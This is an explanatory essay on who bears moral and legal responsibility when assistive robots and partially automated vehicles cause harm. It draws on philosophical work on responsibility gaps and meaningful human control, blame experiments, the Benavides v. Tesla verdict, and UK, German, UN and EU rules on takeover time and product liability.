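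*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a report on drone swarms in disaster response, cites four requirements for effective human oversight: the power to affect the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. A transparent interface supplies at most the first two. It transmits a command just as faithfully when the user gives it in a panic or under threat. Transparent control therefore transfers responsibility to the user only if the user is capable of deciding, which is usually a safe assumption but not for someone with severe dementia.

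Full control may also be too strict a requirement for responsibility. Longo draws on the philosopher Maureen Sie, who compares responsible people to participants in traffic. They generally recognise the reasons that matter, respond as their role requires and answer to others for what they do, without deliberating about every movement. By this standard, someone who lets a prosthetic wrist turn by itself can still be responsible for carrying hot soup over a child's head.

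### Three accidents

Suppose a wheelchair user sees a pedestrian in a narrow passage, has five seconds to stop, and decides to squeeze past. The footplate breaks the pedestrian's ankle. The designer had left out a 10-euro rubber edge that would have reduced the injury to a bruise.

The user had the information, time and means to avoid the collision, and made a bad decision. But the designer could foresee that some users would misjudge a gap. If the manufacturer sells 10,000 chairs, each lasts five years, and there are ten such collisions a year across all of them, the edge would prevent 50 broken ankles at a cost of 2,000 euros per injury prevented. The user is responsible for the collision, and the designer shares responsibility for the broken bone. If the safeguard cost 10,000 euros per chair, preventing each injury would cost 2 million euros, and leaving it out would hardly be a fault.

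*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the simple case with a hammer. The user is responsible for how they use it unless it is defective, for instance if the head comes loose. The wheelchair was not defective in this sense, since it went exactly where the user steered it. Its designer is still at fault for making a predictable mistake more harmful than it had to be.

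A second accident happens a month after the user turned off the chair's automatic stop at steps. He reverses off a kerb he has not noticed and injures a child. He lacks information at that moment, so Guptasarma and Kennedy's claim does not imply that he is responsible. He may still be responsible if he knew what turning off the stop would do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare such cases to a drunk driver, who cannot drive safely but chose to drink knowing that he would drive.

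When a user turns off the stop, his responsibility depends on how well he understood the choice and why he made it. If he did it because of constant false alarms, the designer shares the responsibility. If a carer changed the setting without telling him, the carer is responsible.

In the third accident, a driver sees a man he hates on a crossing and accelerates to hit him. This case already showed that the rule itself needs an exception. The driver has complete control and knowledge, and is fully responsible for the death. But suppose the car could detect the pedestrian and brake, and the designer had programmed it to let a hard press of the accelerator override the brake. The designer could easily have prevented the death and has to justify allowing the override. There may be a good justification, such as letting drivers accelerate out of danger when a shadow falsely triggers the pedestrian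 sensor.

The designer's responsibility also depends on the device's purpose. Di Stefano, Jarrassé and Valera (2022), in *The Ethics of Supernumerary Robotic Limbs*, contrast a hammer, which people can misuse to kill, with an automated third arm that carries a weapon and whose main use is killing. The designer of the weaponised arm shares responsibility for a killing even if the wearer has perfect control, whereas the designer of an ordinary prosthesis does not normally share responsibility for a punch.

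### Transferred or shared?

One person's responsibility can increase without reducing anyone else's. If two people together push an occupied car off a cliff, each is fully responsible for the death. Compensation is different, because the victim's costs are a fixed sum that a court may have to divide.

Transparent control does make the user responsible for the particular choice, such as whether to enter the passage. If the chair's program made that choice, its designer would have to answer for it. The designer remains responsible for the options the user had and for how much harm a mistake could do. Guptasarma and Kennedy's claim is plausible when limited in this way, but it no longer relieves the designer of responsibility for the outcome.

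Di Stefano and colleagues suggest that responsibility for a wearable robotic limb is "distributed", because the limb is partly independent of its wearer. That fits the three accidents, but an investigator would still have to determine who is responsible for what.

### When the user lacks control or knowledge

Suppose a wheelchair stops only when its program estimates at least a 0.1 per cent chance of a staircase ahead. The program estimates 0.08 per cent, so the chair drives on, and the user, who is looking the other way, falls down the stairs. The designer set the threshold and so accepted that some falls would happen. That does not make the designer blameworthy for this fall, since a chair that stopped for every risk, however small, would be useless. But the designer must be able to explain the choice, and deserves blame if it was careless, for instance if nobody considered how badly a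 fall could injure the user.

A clinic that supplied the chair may also be responsible, for example if it raised the threshold to reduce complaints or never showed the user which staircases the sensors miss. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how a pilot relies on engineers, inspectors, mechanics and administrative staff, who have a duty to put the pilot in a position to act responsibly. If they neglect this duty and the pilot is not at fault, responsibility for an accident may fall on them.

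Users can also take on responsibility in advance. Pilots normally leave split-second collision avoidance to an automatic system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite van den Hoven's earlier argument that pilots should still check beforehand, or have someone check for them, whether the cockpit will let them do what they ought to do. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes that people draw up "advance control directives" before deploying autonomous weapons, as a basis for moral and legal responsibility. A wheelchair user could similarly choose a chair that stops at staircases but not at kerbs, and would then share responsibility for a bump at a kerb.

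Accepting an arrangement does little to make a user responsible if the user does not understand it. The pilots of Lion Air Flight 610 could not accept the risks of MCAS because Boeing had not told them about the system. Acceptance also does less to make a user responsible if the user has no real alternative. Someone who decides by tossing a coin could have decided another way, but a person who needs a robot arm to eat may have to take the only one their insurance covers.

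### The responsibility gap and its critics

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term *responsibility gap* in 2004 for cases in which "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them (quoted in Calderonio 2025, *The Start Button Problem*). Matthias was concerned with machines that learn, because they can behave in ways their makers neither programmed nor foresaw.

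Calderonio illustrates the problem with an automated car factory. If a person presses the start button and the robots build the car as designed, that person is responsible for the result. But suppose a part is missing, and the robots redesign the car to do without it. If the altered car hurts someone, it seems too much to hold the person who pressed the button wholly responsible. The user of a prosthetic hand that grasps by itself is in a similar position if the hand chooses a grip that nobody expected.

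Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) distinguish four gaps, which Longo summarises. Suppose a hand with a learned grasping program, supplied by a public health service, crushes a child's finger:

- There is a *culpability gap* if nobody deserves blame.
- There is a *moral accountability gap* if nobody can explain to the family why the hand closed.
- There is a *public accountability gap* if the health service gives citizens no explanation.
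- There is an *active responsibility gap* if, before the accident, nobody was aware, able or motivated enough to prevent it.

These gaps need different remedies. A recording of the hand's sensor data might explain why it closed, but would not show that anybody was at fault. Assigning an engineer to test the hand near children might prevent another injury, but it would be too late to prevent this one.

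Philosophers disagree about whether responsibility gaps exist. Calderonio lists Robert Sparrow among those who believe in them, Sven Nyholm among those who think they can be closed, and Daniel Tigard and Peter Königs among those who reject them. Tigard argues that holding people responsible is a flexible practice that can accommodate new technology. Königs asks those who believe in the gaps to specify when they occur and why they would be a problem.

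For augmentative robots, the critics are right about most cases. The maker of the hand may have been unable to predict that it would grip this finger, but could predict that a learned program would sometimes close on the wrong object. People decided to sell the hand without a limit on its force. If the maker had limited the force, tested the hand thoroughly and warned the user, and the injury still happened, perhaps nobody would deserve blame, but that is also true of some accidents with ordinary doors. With a learning program, however, it may be much harder to find out whether anybody was careless.

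### The nearest person takes the blame

If responsibility is hard to trace, people may assign it to whoever was closest. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls that person a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technical system and the organisation behind it.

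Longo warns that a nominal human supervisor can make this worse. Citing Ben Green (2022), he notes that rules requiring a human in the loop may encourage people to approve whatever the machine proposes, while blame moves from designers and institutions to frontline staff.

The transfer claim could have the same effect if manufacturers applied it without checking that its condition is met. A company could install a stop button on a robot arm, write in the manual that the user is in control at all times, and blame the user for every injury. A button does not give control to someone who cannot reach it, or who learns of the danger a tenth of a second before the collision. Guptasarma and Kennedy make the transfer conditional on the device actually achieving transparency, and a manufacturer who relies on the claim should have to show that its device did.

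### Meaningful human control

The idea of *meaningful human control* comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, in which critics argued that having a human somewhere in the chain of decisions was not enough. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* explains that this person may have too little information and too little time to decide. Guptasarma and Kennedy require enough of both.

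Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give two necessary conditions for meaningful human control. *Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts, so its behavior would change if they did. *Tracing* means that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and their own responsibility for its effects.

They explain tracking with a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It gave correct answers only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it was tracking the snow rather than the animal. It would have labeled a husky in snow as a wolf.

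Guptasarma and Kennedy mention avoiding a bystander's face while gesturing with a prosthetic arm. Suppose someone telling a story at dinner swings the arm at 2 metres per second just as a waiter leans in from behind. The arm detects the waiter's face 40 centimetres away, 0.2 seconds before it would hit him, and brakes. The user didn't know the waiter was there and had no time to react, so the rule permits the override.

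The override can also count as human control, even though the user commanded the opposite. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), a study of Tesla users, distinguishes drivers' moral, strategic, tactical and operational reasons, which range from respecting regulations to turning the wheel. The arm acts against the user's operational reason, to finish the gesture, but serves the moral reason not to hurt people. To show that the arm tracks this moral reason, we would have to vary the situation.

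| Situation | Information-and-time rule | Tracking |
|---|---|---|
| A waiter leans in unseen | The arm may brake | Braking serves the user's reason not to hurt people |
| The user reaches slowly to stroke a partner's cheek | The arm must obey | Braking would ignore the user's reason |
| The arm mistakes a portrait for a person during a quick gesture | The rule does not consider whether the arm is mistaken | Braking responds to a danger that does not exist |
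| The user calmly decides to slap a guest | The arm must obey, and the user is responsible | The answer depends on whose reasons count |

If the arm brakes for the portrait and the partner's cheek as well as for the waiter, it is tracking faces, just as the program tracked snow. The information-and-time rule is clearer in the example of the slap. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the view that a system must track good reasons, not whatever happens to move its user. On that view, an arm that carries out the slap is not under meaningful control, even if the need for self-defence is a reason to build an arm that obeys.

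Tracing is more useful after an accident. Suppose the arm stops so abruptly that the glass in its hand flies into another guest's face. Guptasarma and Kennedy's claim does not make this user responsible, but they do not explain who is. Tracing leads to people who may be responsible, such as the engineer who set the braking force and the prosthetist who switched the function on. The user may also be responsible if the prosthetist had demonstrated the stop and the user still chose to gesture with a full glass.

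The wearer of an augmentative robot, though, should also understand when it will act alone, because the wearer is supposed to be the one who acts. Requiring only one informed person doesn't ensure this, since an engineer in another country could understand the arm perfectly while its wearer had no idea that it could brake.

Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, report that meaningful human control has no universally accepted definition and that the United States has criticised the concept as subjective. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) tries to measure it by combining drivers' own reports with measures of their behaviour in partly automated cars.

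### Responsibility should not exceed ability

Frank Flemisch and colleagues proposed a principle that is easier to apply, which Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Authority is what a person is permitted to control, and ability is what they can control with their skills, information, tools and time. People should have authority only over tasks they can perform, and should be responsible only for tasks they have authority over.

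Suppose a self-steering wheelchair returns control to its user half a second before it hits a wall. The user has full authority over the chair but cannot respond in time, so it would be wrong to hold the user responsible for the collision. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues make the same point about a car that alerts its driver at the last second.

Mica Endsley's "automation conundrum", cited in *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics* (Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues, 2024), is that the more reliable an automatic system becomes, the less likely its operators are to notice critical information and take over when needed. A manufacturer that improves a car's automatic steering but keeps telling drivers that they are responsible at all times is therefore holding them responsible for a task they have become less able to do. Reinmund and colleagues also ask who should be accountable when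 control of a robot changes unexpectedly, and report finding few if any studies that connect responsibility with robots whose autonomy varies during use.

If applied only to the moment of the accident, the principle would excuse a drunk driver, who can no longer drive safely. It must also cover the time when people could still choose, such as before the first drink or when they turned off a safeguard. The principle also sets only an upper limit on responsibility. Someone with the ability and authority to stop a robot may be responsible for failing to do so, but the designer may be too.

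### What a record would have to show

After an accident, someone has to establish whether the user had the information, time and means to prevent it. Suppose a wheelchair reverses off a step. If a recording shows that the chair said "step" 3 seconds before the fall, even a surprised user had time to stop and could be responsible for ignoring the warning. If the warning came half a second before the fall, the user could not be responsible for ignoring it, even though the fall would look the same to a bystander.

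| Question | What the record should contain |
|---|---|
| What could the user perceive? | Every warning, with its time, its volume and the background noise; for a remote robot, the picture on the screen |
| What did the user command? | The original joystick, muscle or brain signal, and any attempt to stop the robot |
| What did the robot do with the command? | The signal sent to the motors, the measurements behind it and the version of the program |
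| Who had changed the safeguards? | Every change of setting, with its date, who made it and what they had been told |

The log needs separate entries for the user's command and the command sent to the motors, because a safety filter may have altered the user's command. If the log recorded only the robot's movement, an investigator could attribute the filter's change to the user.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would also record decisions made long before the accident. They want people who make a morally important decision to know at the time that they are responsible for it (a forward link), and investigators to be able to trace a harmful outcome to the decisions behind it (a backward link). For the wheelchair on the stairs, the file should show who chose the 0.1 per cent threshold and why. Longo similarly wants records to include the reasons available at the time as well as the outcomes,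 and cites proposals for "ethical black boxes" that make tampering evident.

Such a record is useful to the user only if the user can see it. If only the manufacturer holds the data, it could produce them when they incriminate the user and withhold them when they don't. But a prosthetic hand that stored everything would record its wearer's most private movements. It could instead hold only the last 30 seconds of data, overwriting anything older, and save them only after a fall, a collision or a request from the user. It would need to store changes of settings permanently, because a change made a month earlier may explain an accident.

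Even a complete record shows what information was available to the user, but not whether the user noticed it. The chair may have said "step" loudly enough for most people, but not for someone with poor hearing. Longo, again following Sie, distinguishes between people who were overloaded or not competent, people who culpably broke a rule, and people who reasonably disagree with the rule. A user who reversed after the warning could belong to any of these groups, so the investigator also has to ask the user.

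## Whom people and the law hold responsible when the user could not respond

After an accident, an investigator can ask what the user noticed, but newspaper readers, jurors and legislators also decide who was at fault, and they may give the user's situation much less thought. Guptasarma and Kennedy hold users responsible only if they had the information and the time to respond. In experiments about car crashes, people often blame a driver who had neither. Some traffic laws instead protect the driver until a warning period has run out.

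### Drivers who could not take over in time

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, recruited 250 licensed drivers online and had each read about one crash. In every version, a partially automated car drove without trouble for a long time, then a dangerous situation arose and the car asked the driver to take over. The driver failed to do so, and the car crashed.

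*Who's to blame when partially automated vehicles crash?* (Young, 2022) describes five versions of a scenario. In one, the driver had been paying attention. In the other four, the driver had been distracted for either seconds or minutes, either by the car's entertainment system (such as a display of the day's news) or by their own thoughts (such as what to have for dinner). Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how aware the driver was, whether the driver could have taken control, and how responsible the driver, the car and the manufacturer each were.

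Participants rated distracted drivers about 31 points less aware than attentive ones, and the less aware they considered a driver, the less able to take control they thought the driver was. But the driver's perceived ability had no significant effect on how responsible they held the driver. They held distracted drivers about 10 points more responsible than attentive ones, and it made no significant difference whether the drivers had chosen the distraction. Overall, participants held the car about 65 points and the manufacturer about 56 points less responsible than the driver, and they did not shift responsibility to either when the driver was less able to respond.

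The lack of a significant effect does not rule out a small one. According to the estimate, participants assigned 3.5 points less responsibility to a driver they considered 50 points less able. At the upper end of the 99 per cent confidence interval, the reduction would be 11.5 points, which is still far from the balance between responsibility and ability that Flemisch proposed.

The result conflicts directly with Guptasarma and Kennedy's rule. Participants held the distracted driver responsible even though they recognised that the driver had lost track of the road and that a sudden request left too little time to regain the missing information.

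Many participants explained that they held the driver responsible because the driver had chosen to buy or drive such a car, should have known from the manual what it required, and should have foreseen that the automation could fail. People blame drunk drivers on similar grounds. The comparison works fairly well for a driver who reads the news at the wheel, but badly for one whose mind wanders after an hour of watching a car steer itself, because nobody decides to let that happen and the automation helps to cause it. Beckers and colleagues point out that even highly trained pilots struggle to supervise an autopilot for long periods. The few participants who mentioned such human limits assigned less responsibility to the driver. Better information might therefore change people's judgement, but the experiment did not test this. Of the 250 participants, 201 had rarely or never driven a partially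 automated car.

Beckers and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which people blamed a fully autonomous car or its manufacturer if the car had no steering wheel, pedals or off switch. If the person inside could override the car, people held that person about as responsible as someone driving manually. So the mere presence of a control seems to strongly affect whom people hold responsible, even when the user has no time to use it.

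### When both the driver and the car make a mistake

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) examined two kinds of crash in imagined cars. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who was supposed to correct the main driver's mistakes, and either could be a human or a machine. In one kind of crash, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver swerved into a pedestrian. In the other, the main driver headed for a pedestrian and the second driver did nothing. If the second driver is a machine, the first crash results from a needless override and the other from a failure to override.

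When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver, whether human or machine. When both made a mistake, they blamed the human more. The table shows how large the difference was in each of the five studies.

| Study | Participants compared | What they read | Extra blame for the human, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short descriptions, with every pairing of human and machine | 16.9 |
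| 2 | 382 | Short descriptions, with one human and one machine | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | A choice between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Imitation newspaper articles | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000 | Imitation newspaper articles, read by a representative US sample | 2.6 |

Every study found a difference in the same direction, but the fifth, which has by far the best sample, found the smallest, at 2.6 points. That gap is weak support for Awad and colleagues' conclusion that juries would be too lenient towards manufacturers and that national safety rules may have to make up for it.

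The presence of a human clearly reduced the blame on the machine in the first study. A machine that shared the car with another machine received 68 points of blame for a missed correction. When it shared the car with a human, it received 57 points if it was the main driver and the human was supposed to correct it, and 53 if the roles were reversed. In an earlier version of the paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), participants rated humans and machines as equally competent both before and after reading about the crash, so they did not simply expect less of the machine.

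In the first study, a machine that wrongly overrode a careful human received about 83 points of blame, compared with 53 for one that failed to correct a human's mistake. A manufacturer that wanted only to avoid blame would therefore have a reason to make its robot intervene too rarely. Awad and colleagues warn that drivers, too, might learn not to correct a machine's wrongful override, so that the blame falls on the machine. That would be dangerous in itself, and the program would lose the evidence that the user's resistance provides.

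### Autonomy, explanations and blame

In the experiment reported in *Who Should I Blame?* (Kim and Hinds, 2006), people gave a more autonomous robot more credit and more blame, and gave less of both to themselves and the other participants. When the robot explained its behaviour, they blamed the other participants less but did not blame the robot less. An explanation may therefore help the people around a robot more than it helps the manufacturer. For example, people might blame a wheelchair user less for blocking a doorway if the wheelchair announces why it has stopped.

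NC State University reports a similar effect of autonomy in *Attributing Blame to Robots*, by Furlough, Stokes and Gillan. Participants usually blamed the robot when they learned that it was autonomous and that the human was only monitoring it. *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (Kneer and Stuart, 2021) describes an AI system that risked poisoning people with a new fertiliser. The more sophisticated the system was, the more blame participants shifted to it from its user.

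People who blame a machine more do not always blame the humans involved less, though. Across the three experiments of *Hazardous machinery*, participants blamed a machine more if it was described as an autonomous robot or was more sophisticated. But they blamed the people responsible for its safe operation about as much in either case. This fits the view that responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided between people and machines.

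These results seem to contradict those of Beckers and colleagues, whose drivers were also only monitoring a machine. This may be because people judge users by the role they accepted rather than by what they could do at the time. The driver of a partially automated car has agreed to watch the road and take over. But in *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, by McManus, Mesick and Rutchick, participants shifted blame away from drivers and soldiers who were less involved in the harm or did not know about the programming that led to it. None of the experiments compared the two explanations directly, so this remains a guess. If it is right, the way manufacturers describe the user's job can influence how much people blame the user.

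All of these experiments concern vehicles, weapons, industrial machines and similar systems, and their results may not carry over to a prosthesis or an exoskeleton. People blamed the drivers mainly for choosing the car. Someone who needs a powered hand to cook has much less choice, and people might blame them less for that reason. But people might also regard the hand as part of its wearer and blame the wearer for whatever it does. An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by describing the same broken finger as caused by a natural hand, a prosthetic hand under muscle control or a prosthetic hand that closed by itself.

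### How responsible drivers feel

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, asked drivers for their own views. Twenty-four people from Delft University of Technology overtook slower vehicles in a simulator while a program helped to steer. In one mode, the driver and the program both applied force to the wheel continuously. In the other, the program steered alone until the driver turned the wheel hard enough, and it began to take over again once the driver had eased off for a second. In every drive with the program, it steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to prevent the crash. The participants knew the program might make such mistakes.

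After each drive, they rated how much control they had and how responsible they felt. Their feeling of responsibility was not detectably related to how often they had intervened or how far they had taken the car from the program's route. They felt more in control on drives where they had reacted later, the opposite of what George and colleagues had expected. A late reaction may make drivers feel more in control because it requires a larger correction, which they are more likely to notice.

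George and colleagues call these results preliminary because they studied a small group of similar people. But if the link between late reactions and felt control is real, a driver's testimony after a crash that they felt in control is weak evidence of whether they had time to respond.

The mode of steering affected how much time drivers had. They reacted sooner when they shared the steering with the program than when they had to take over, and they kept farther from the motorcyclist. A manufacturer therefore influences how much time the user has, and should not treat a slow reaction as solely the user's fault. Some participants commented that they felt less responsible when the road was monotonous, their hands were off the wheel, or the wheel pushed them into a movement.

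### From imagined crashes to a real jury

Imagined crashes let researchers change one detail, such as the driver's distraction, and keep everything else the same, which no set of real accidents allows. Researchers can therefore learn which facts people consider relevant. Awad and colleagues add that research has found differences between imagined and real cases mostly in how people themselves would act, and less in how they judge others.

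These experiments cannot predict the outcome of a trial. Their participants read a few sentences, whereas jurors may spend weeks listening to witnesses and experts on reaction times. Real cases also involve photographs of the victim, newspaper comments and rumours. After a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, a story spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, but investigators found no evidence of it. Surveys of whom people blame also cannot establish who deserves blame, however accurate they are.

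One of the best-known trials, *Benavides v. Tesla*, concerned a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car crossed a T-junction at about 100 kilometres per hour and struck a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. McGee's foot was on the accelerator, which prevented the car's cruise control from braking. Tesla argued that he alone was responsible. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had encouraged drivers to trust Autopilot too much and had let them use it on roads it was not designed for.

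On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 per cent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. It set compensation at 129 million dollars, of which Tesla's share was about 43 million, and added 200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. Tesla therefore faced a total of about 243 million dollars, although the jury held it less responsible than McGee. McGee had already settled with the victims' side. Tesla announced that it would appeal, so this one verdict does not settle the law.

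As in the experiments, the human received the larger share of responsibility. But the jury did not show the manufacturer the leniency that Awad and colleagues had feared. McGee had no information about the junction because he had chosen to look away. He was responsible for reaching for the phone, while Tesla had decided where drivers could switch on the system and how closely it monitored them. Responsibility for the wheelchair accident in the narrow passage divides in much the same way. A case in which the driver's attention had drifted without any phone would have been more revealing.

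### How the UK's law protects a user who is not driving

Legislators can decide in advance who is responsible instead of leaving the question to a jury. The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates the role of the "user-in-charge", a person who sits in a self-driving car and could control it but is not doing so. While the authorised self-driving feature is on, this person commits no offence through the way the car drives, such as when it runs a red light. The company designated as the "authorised self-driving entity" has general responsibility for keeping the car safe and legal.

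The car may issue a "transition demand", which asks the user to take control within a certain period. The government has to set requirements for such demands, and the Act lists what they must achieve as far as is practicable:

- Anyone who might legally be the user must be able to perceive the demand, including users with disabilities.
- The period must be long enough for the user to prepare to take control and then take it.
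- The car must continue to drive itself safely and legally during the period.
- The car must alert the user again when the period ends.
- The car must cope safely if the user has still not taken over.

The first two points are close to Guptasarma and Kennedy's information and time, and the user's immunity under the Act depends on them. If a car gives its user ten seconds to respond and hits a cyclist after eight, the user is immune from prosecution for the driving. If it hits the cyclist after twelve, the immunity has normally ended. But the immunity continues if the collision happened because the car did not meet the last requirement, which is to deal safely with a user who does not respond. Losing the immunity does not make the user guilty, since the Act does not attribute to the user movements that the user did not cause.

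The Act also covers cars that return control too late. A user who takes the wheel half a second before a crash is no longer the user-in-charge, but keeps the immunity if the car's earlier actions caused the crash and the user then drove as well as a careful and competent driver could in the circumstances. The law therefore judges the driver by what was possible in that half second, but the participants in the study by Beckers and colleagues did not.

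Users are still responsible for some earlier choices. The immunity does not cover the user's own condition, so a user can still be liable for being drunk. It also does not cover someone who deliberately tampers with the car so that it drives itself where it should not. Users commit a separate offence if they switch on the self-driving feature when it would have been obvious to a careful person that the car was in a dangerous state.

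The burden of proof is the weakest point for users, because anyone who claims the immunity in court must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not run out. They can hardly do that without access to the car's records.

The immunity is also narrow. A car counts as driving autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. Drivers who must supervise their car all the time, such as those in the experiment by Beckers and colleagues, get no immunity, although they face the same problem of regaining control too late. McGee would not have qualified either. The immunity did not take effect at once, because the section that defines the user-in-charge was not in force when the Act received Royal Assent in May 2024. In June 2025, the UK government said it planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

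### Germany's "sufficient" time and the ten-second rule

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to let drivers of highly automated cars turn their attention away from the road, as long as they stay alert enough to take over when necessary. The car must request a takeover with "sufficient" time in reserve, and the driver must then respond without undue delay. The driver must also take over without a request if it is obvious that the system is no longer working as intended, for instance because other drivers keep honking at the car.

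This second duty requires more of the driver than Guptasarma and Kennedy do. It covers what the driver *should* have noticed as well as what they did notice, so a driver can be at fault because they lacked information. The statute leaves the courts to decide the hard question of how much a person may overlook while legally reading their emails.

German law separates compensation from fault more clearly than the jury in Miami did. The keeper of a vehicle, usually its owner, is generally liable for the damage it causes, even if nobody made a mistake. The driver is also liable unless they show they were not at fault. An injured pedestrian can therefore receive compensation without proving that the driver had enough time to respond. The statute also requires the car to record when control changes between the driver and the system and when the system asks the driver to take over. These records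 may help the driver as well as the victim.

Neither the British nor the German statute specifies a number of seconds, but a technical rule for cars that keep their lane by themselves on motorways, UN Regulation 157, does. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car normally waits at least ten seconds before it begins a manoeuvre to bring itself safely to a stop. In ten seconds, a car travels 167 metres at 60 kilometres per hour and 361 metres at 130, so it has to detect most problems a long way ahead. It must brake or swerve by itself to avoid sudden dangers.

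Ten seconds is plenty for a driver who only has to press a brake pedal, but one who has been watching a film has to look up, understand the traffic and find the controls, which may take much of that time. A fixed number is easy to test, but it will be too short for some drivers and unnecessarily long for others. The British and German wording can allow for the individual user, but it leaves manufacturers unsure how much time is enough.

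### Product liability in the EU

These traffic rules offer little help to someone with a prosthetic hand. The EU's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers all kinds of products, including software, and applies to those that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers pay for injuries that a defective product causes, even if they were not careless. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

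The directive has no test of whether the user had time to respond, but several of its criteria are relevant. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product and the specific needs of its intended users. A wheelchair whose warning gives a healthy person enough time to respond could therefore be defective if it is meant for people who move their hands slowly. For a product whose purpose is to prevent damage, courts must also consider any failure to fulfil that purpose, such as an automatic stop missing a staircase. A single miss need not prove a defect, however, because no sensor detects every staircase.

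The effect of a user's mistake depends on who is hurt. If a user falls down the stairs because the automatic stop was defective and they were also careless, the court may reduce their compensation. If the chair injures a passer-by, the user's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the passer-by, though the manufacturer may try to recover some of the money from the user. In Miami, by contrast, Tesla was liable for only its 33 per cent share of the compensation.

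The directive also removes much of the advantage a manufacturer has from holding the only copy of the data. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the chair's log. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

| Rule or case | What counts as enough time | What happens if the user does not respond |
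|---|---|---|
| *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* | Long enough to prepare to take control and take it | The user's immunity ends, unless the car failed to cope safely |
| German Road Traffic Act | A "sufficient" reserve of time | The driver may be at fault; the keeper is generally liable for the damage |
| UN Regulation 157 | Normally at least 10 seconds | The car brings itself to a stop |
| EU Product Liability Directive | No set period | The manufacturer pays if the product was defective |
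| *Benavides v. Tesla* | No set period | The jury divided responsibility by percentage |

A powered wheelchair could not meet a ten-second rule. At 1.5 metres per second, it travels 15 metres in ten seconds, which is longer than most rooms, and its sensors may detect a step only from 1.5 metres away. But a wheelchair, unlike a car on a motorway, can usually stop safely where it is. A law could therefore require the chair to stop and wait for the user's decision, without setting a time limit for the response.
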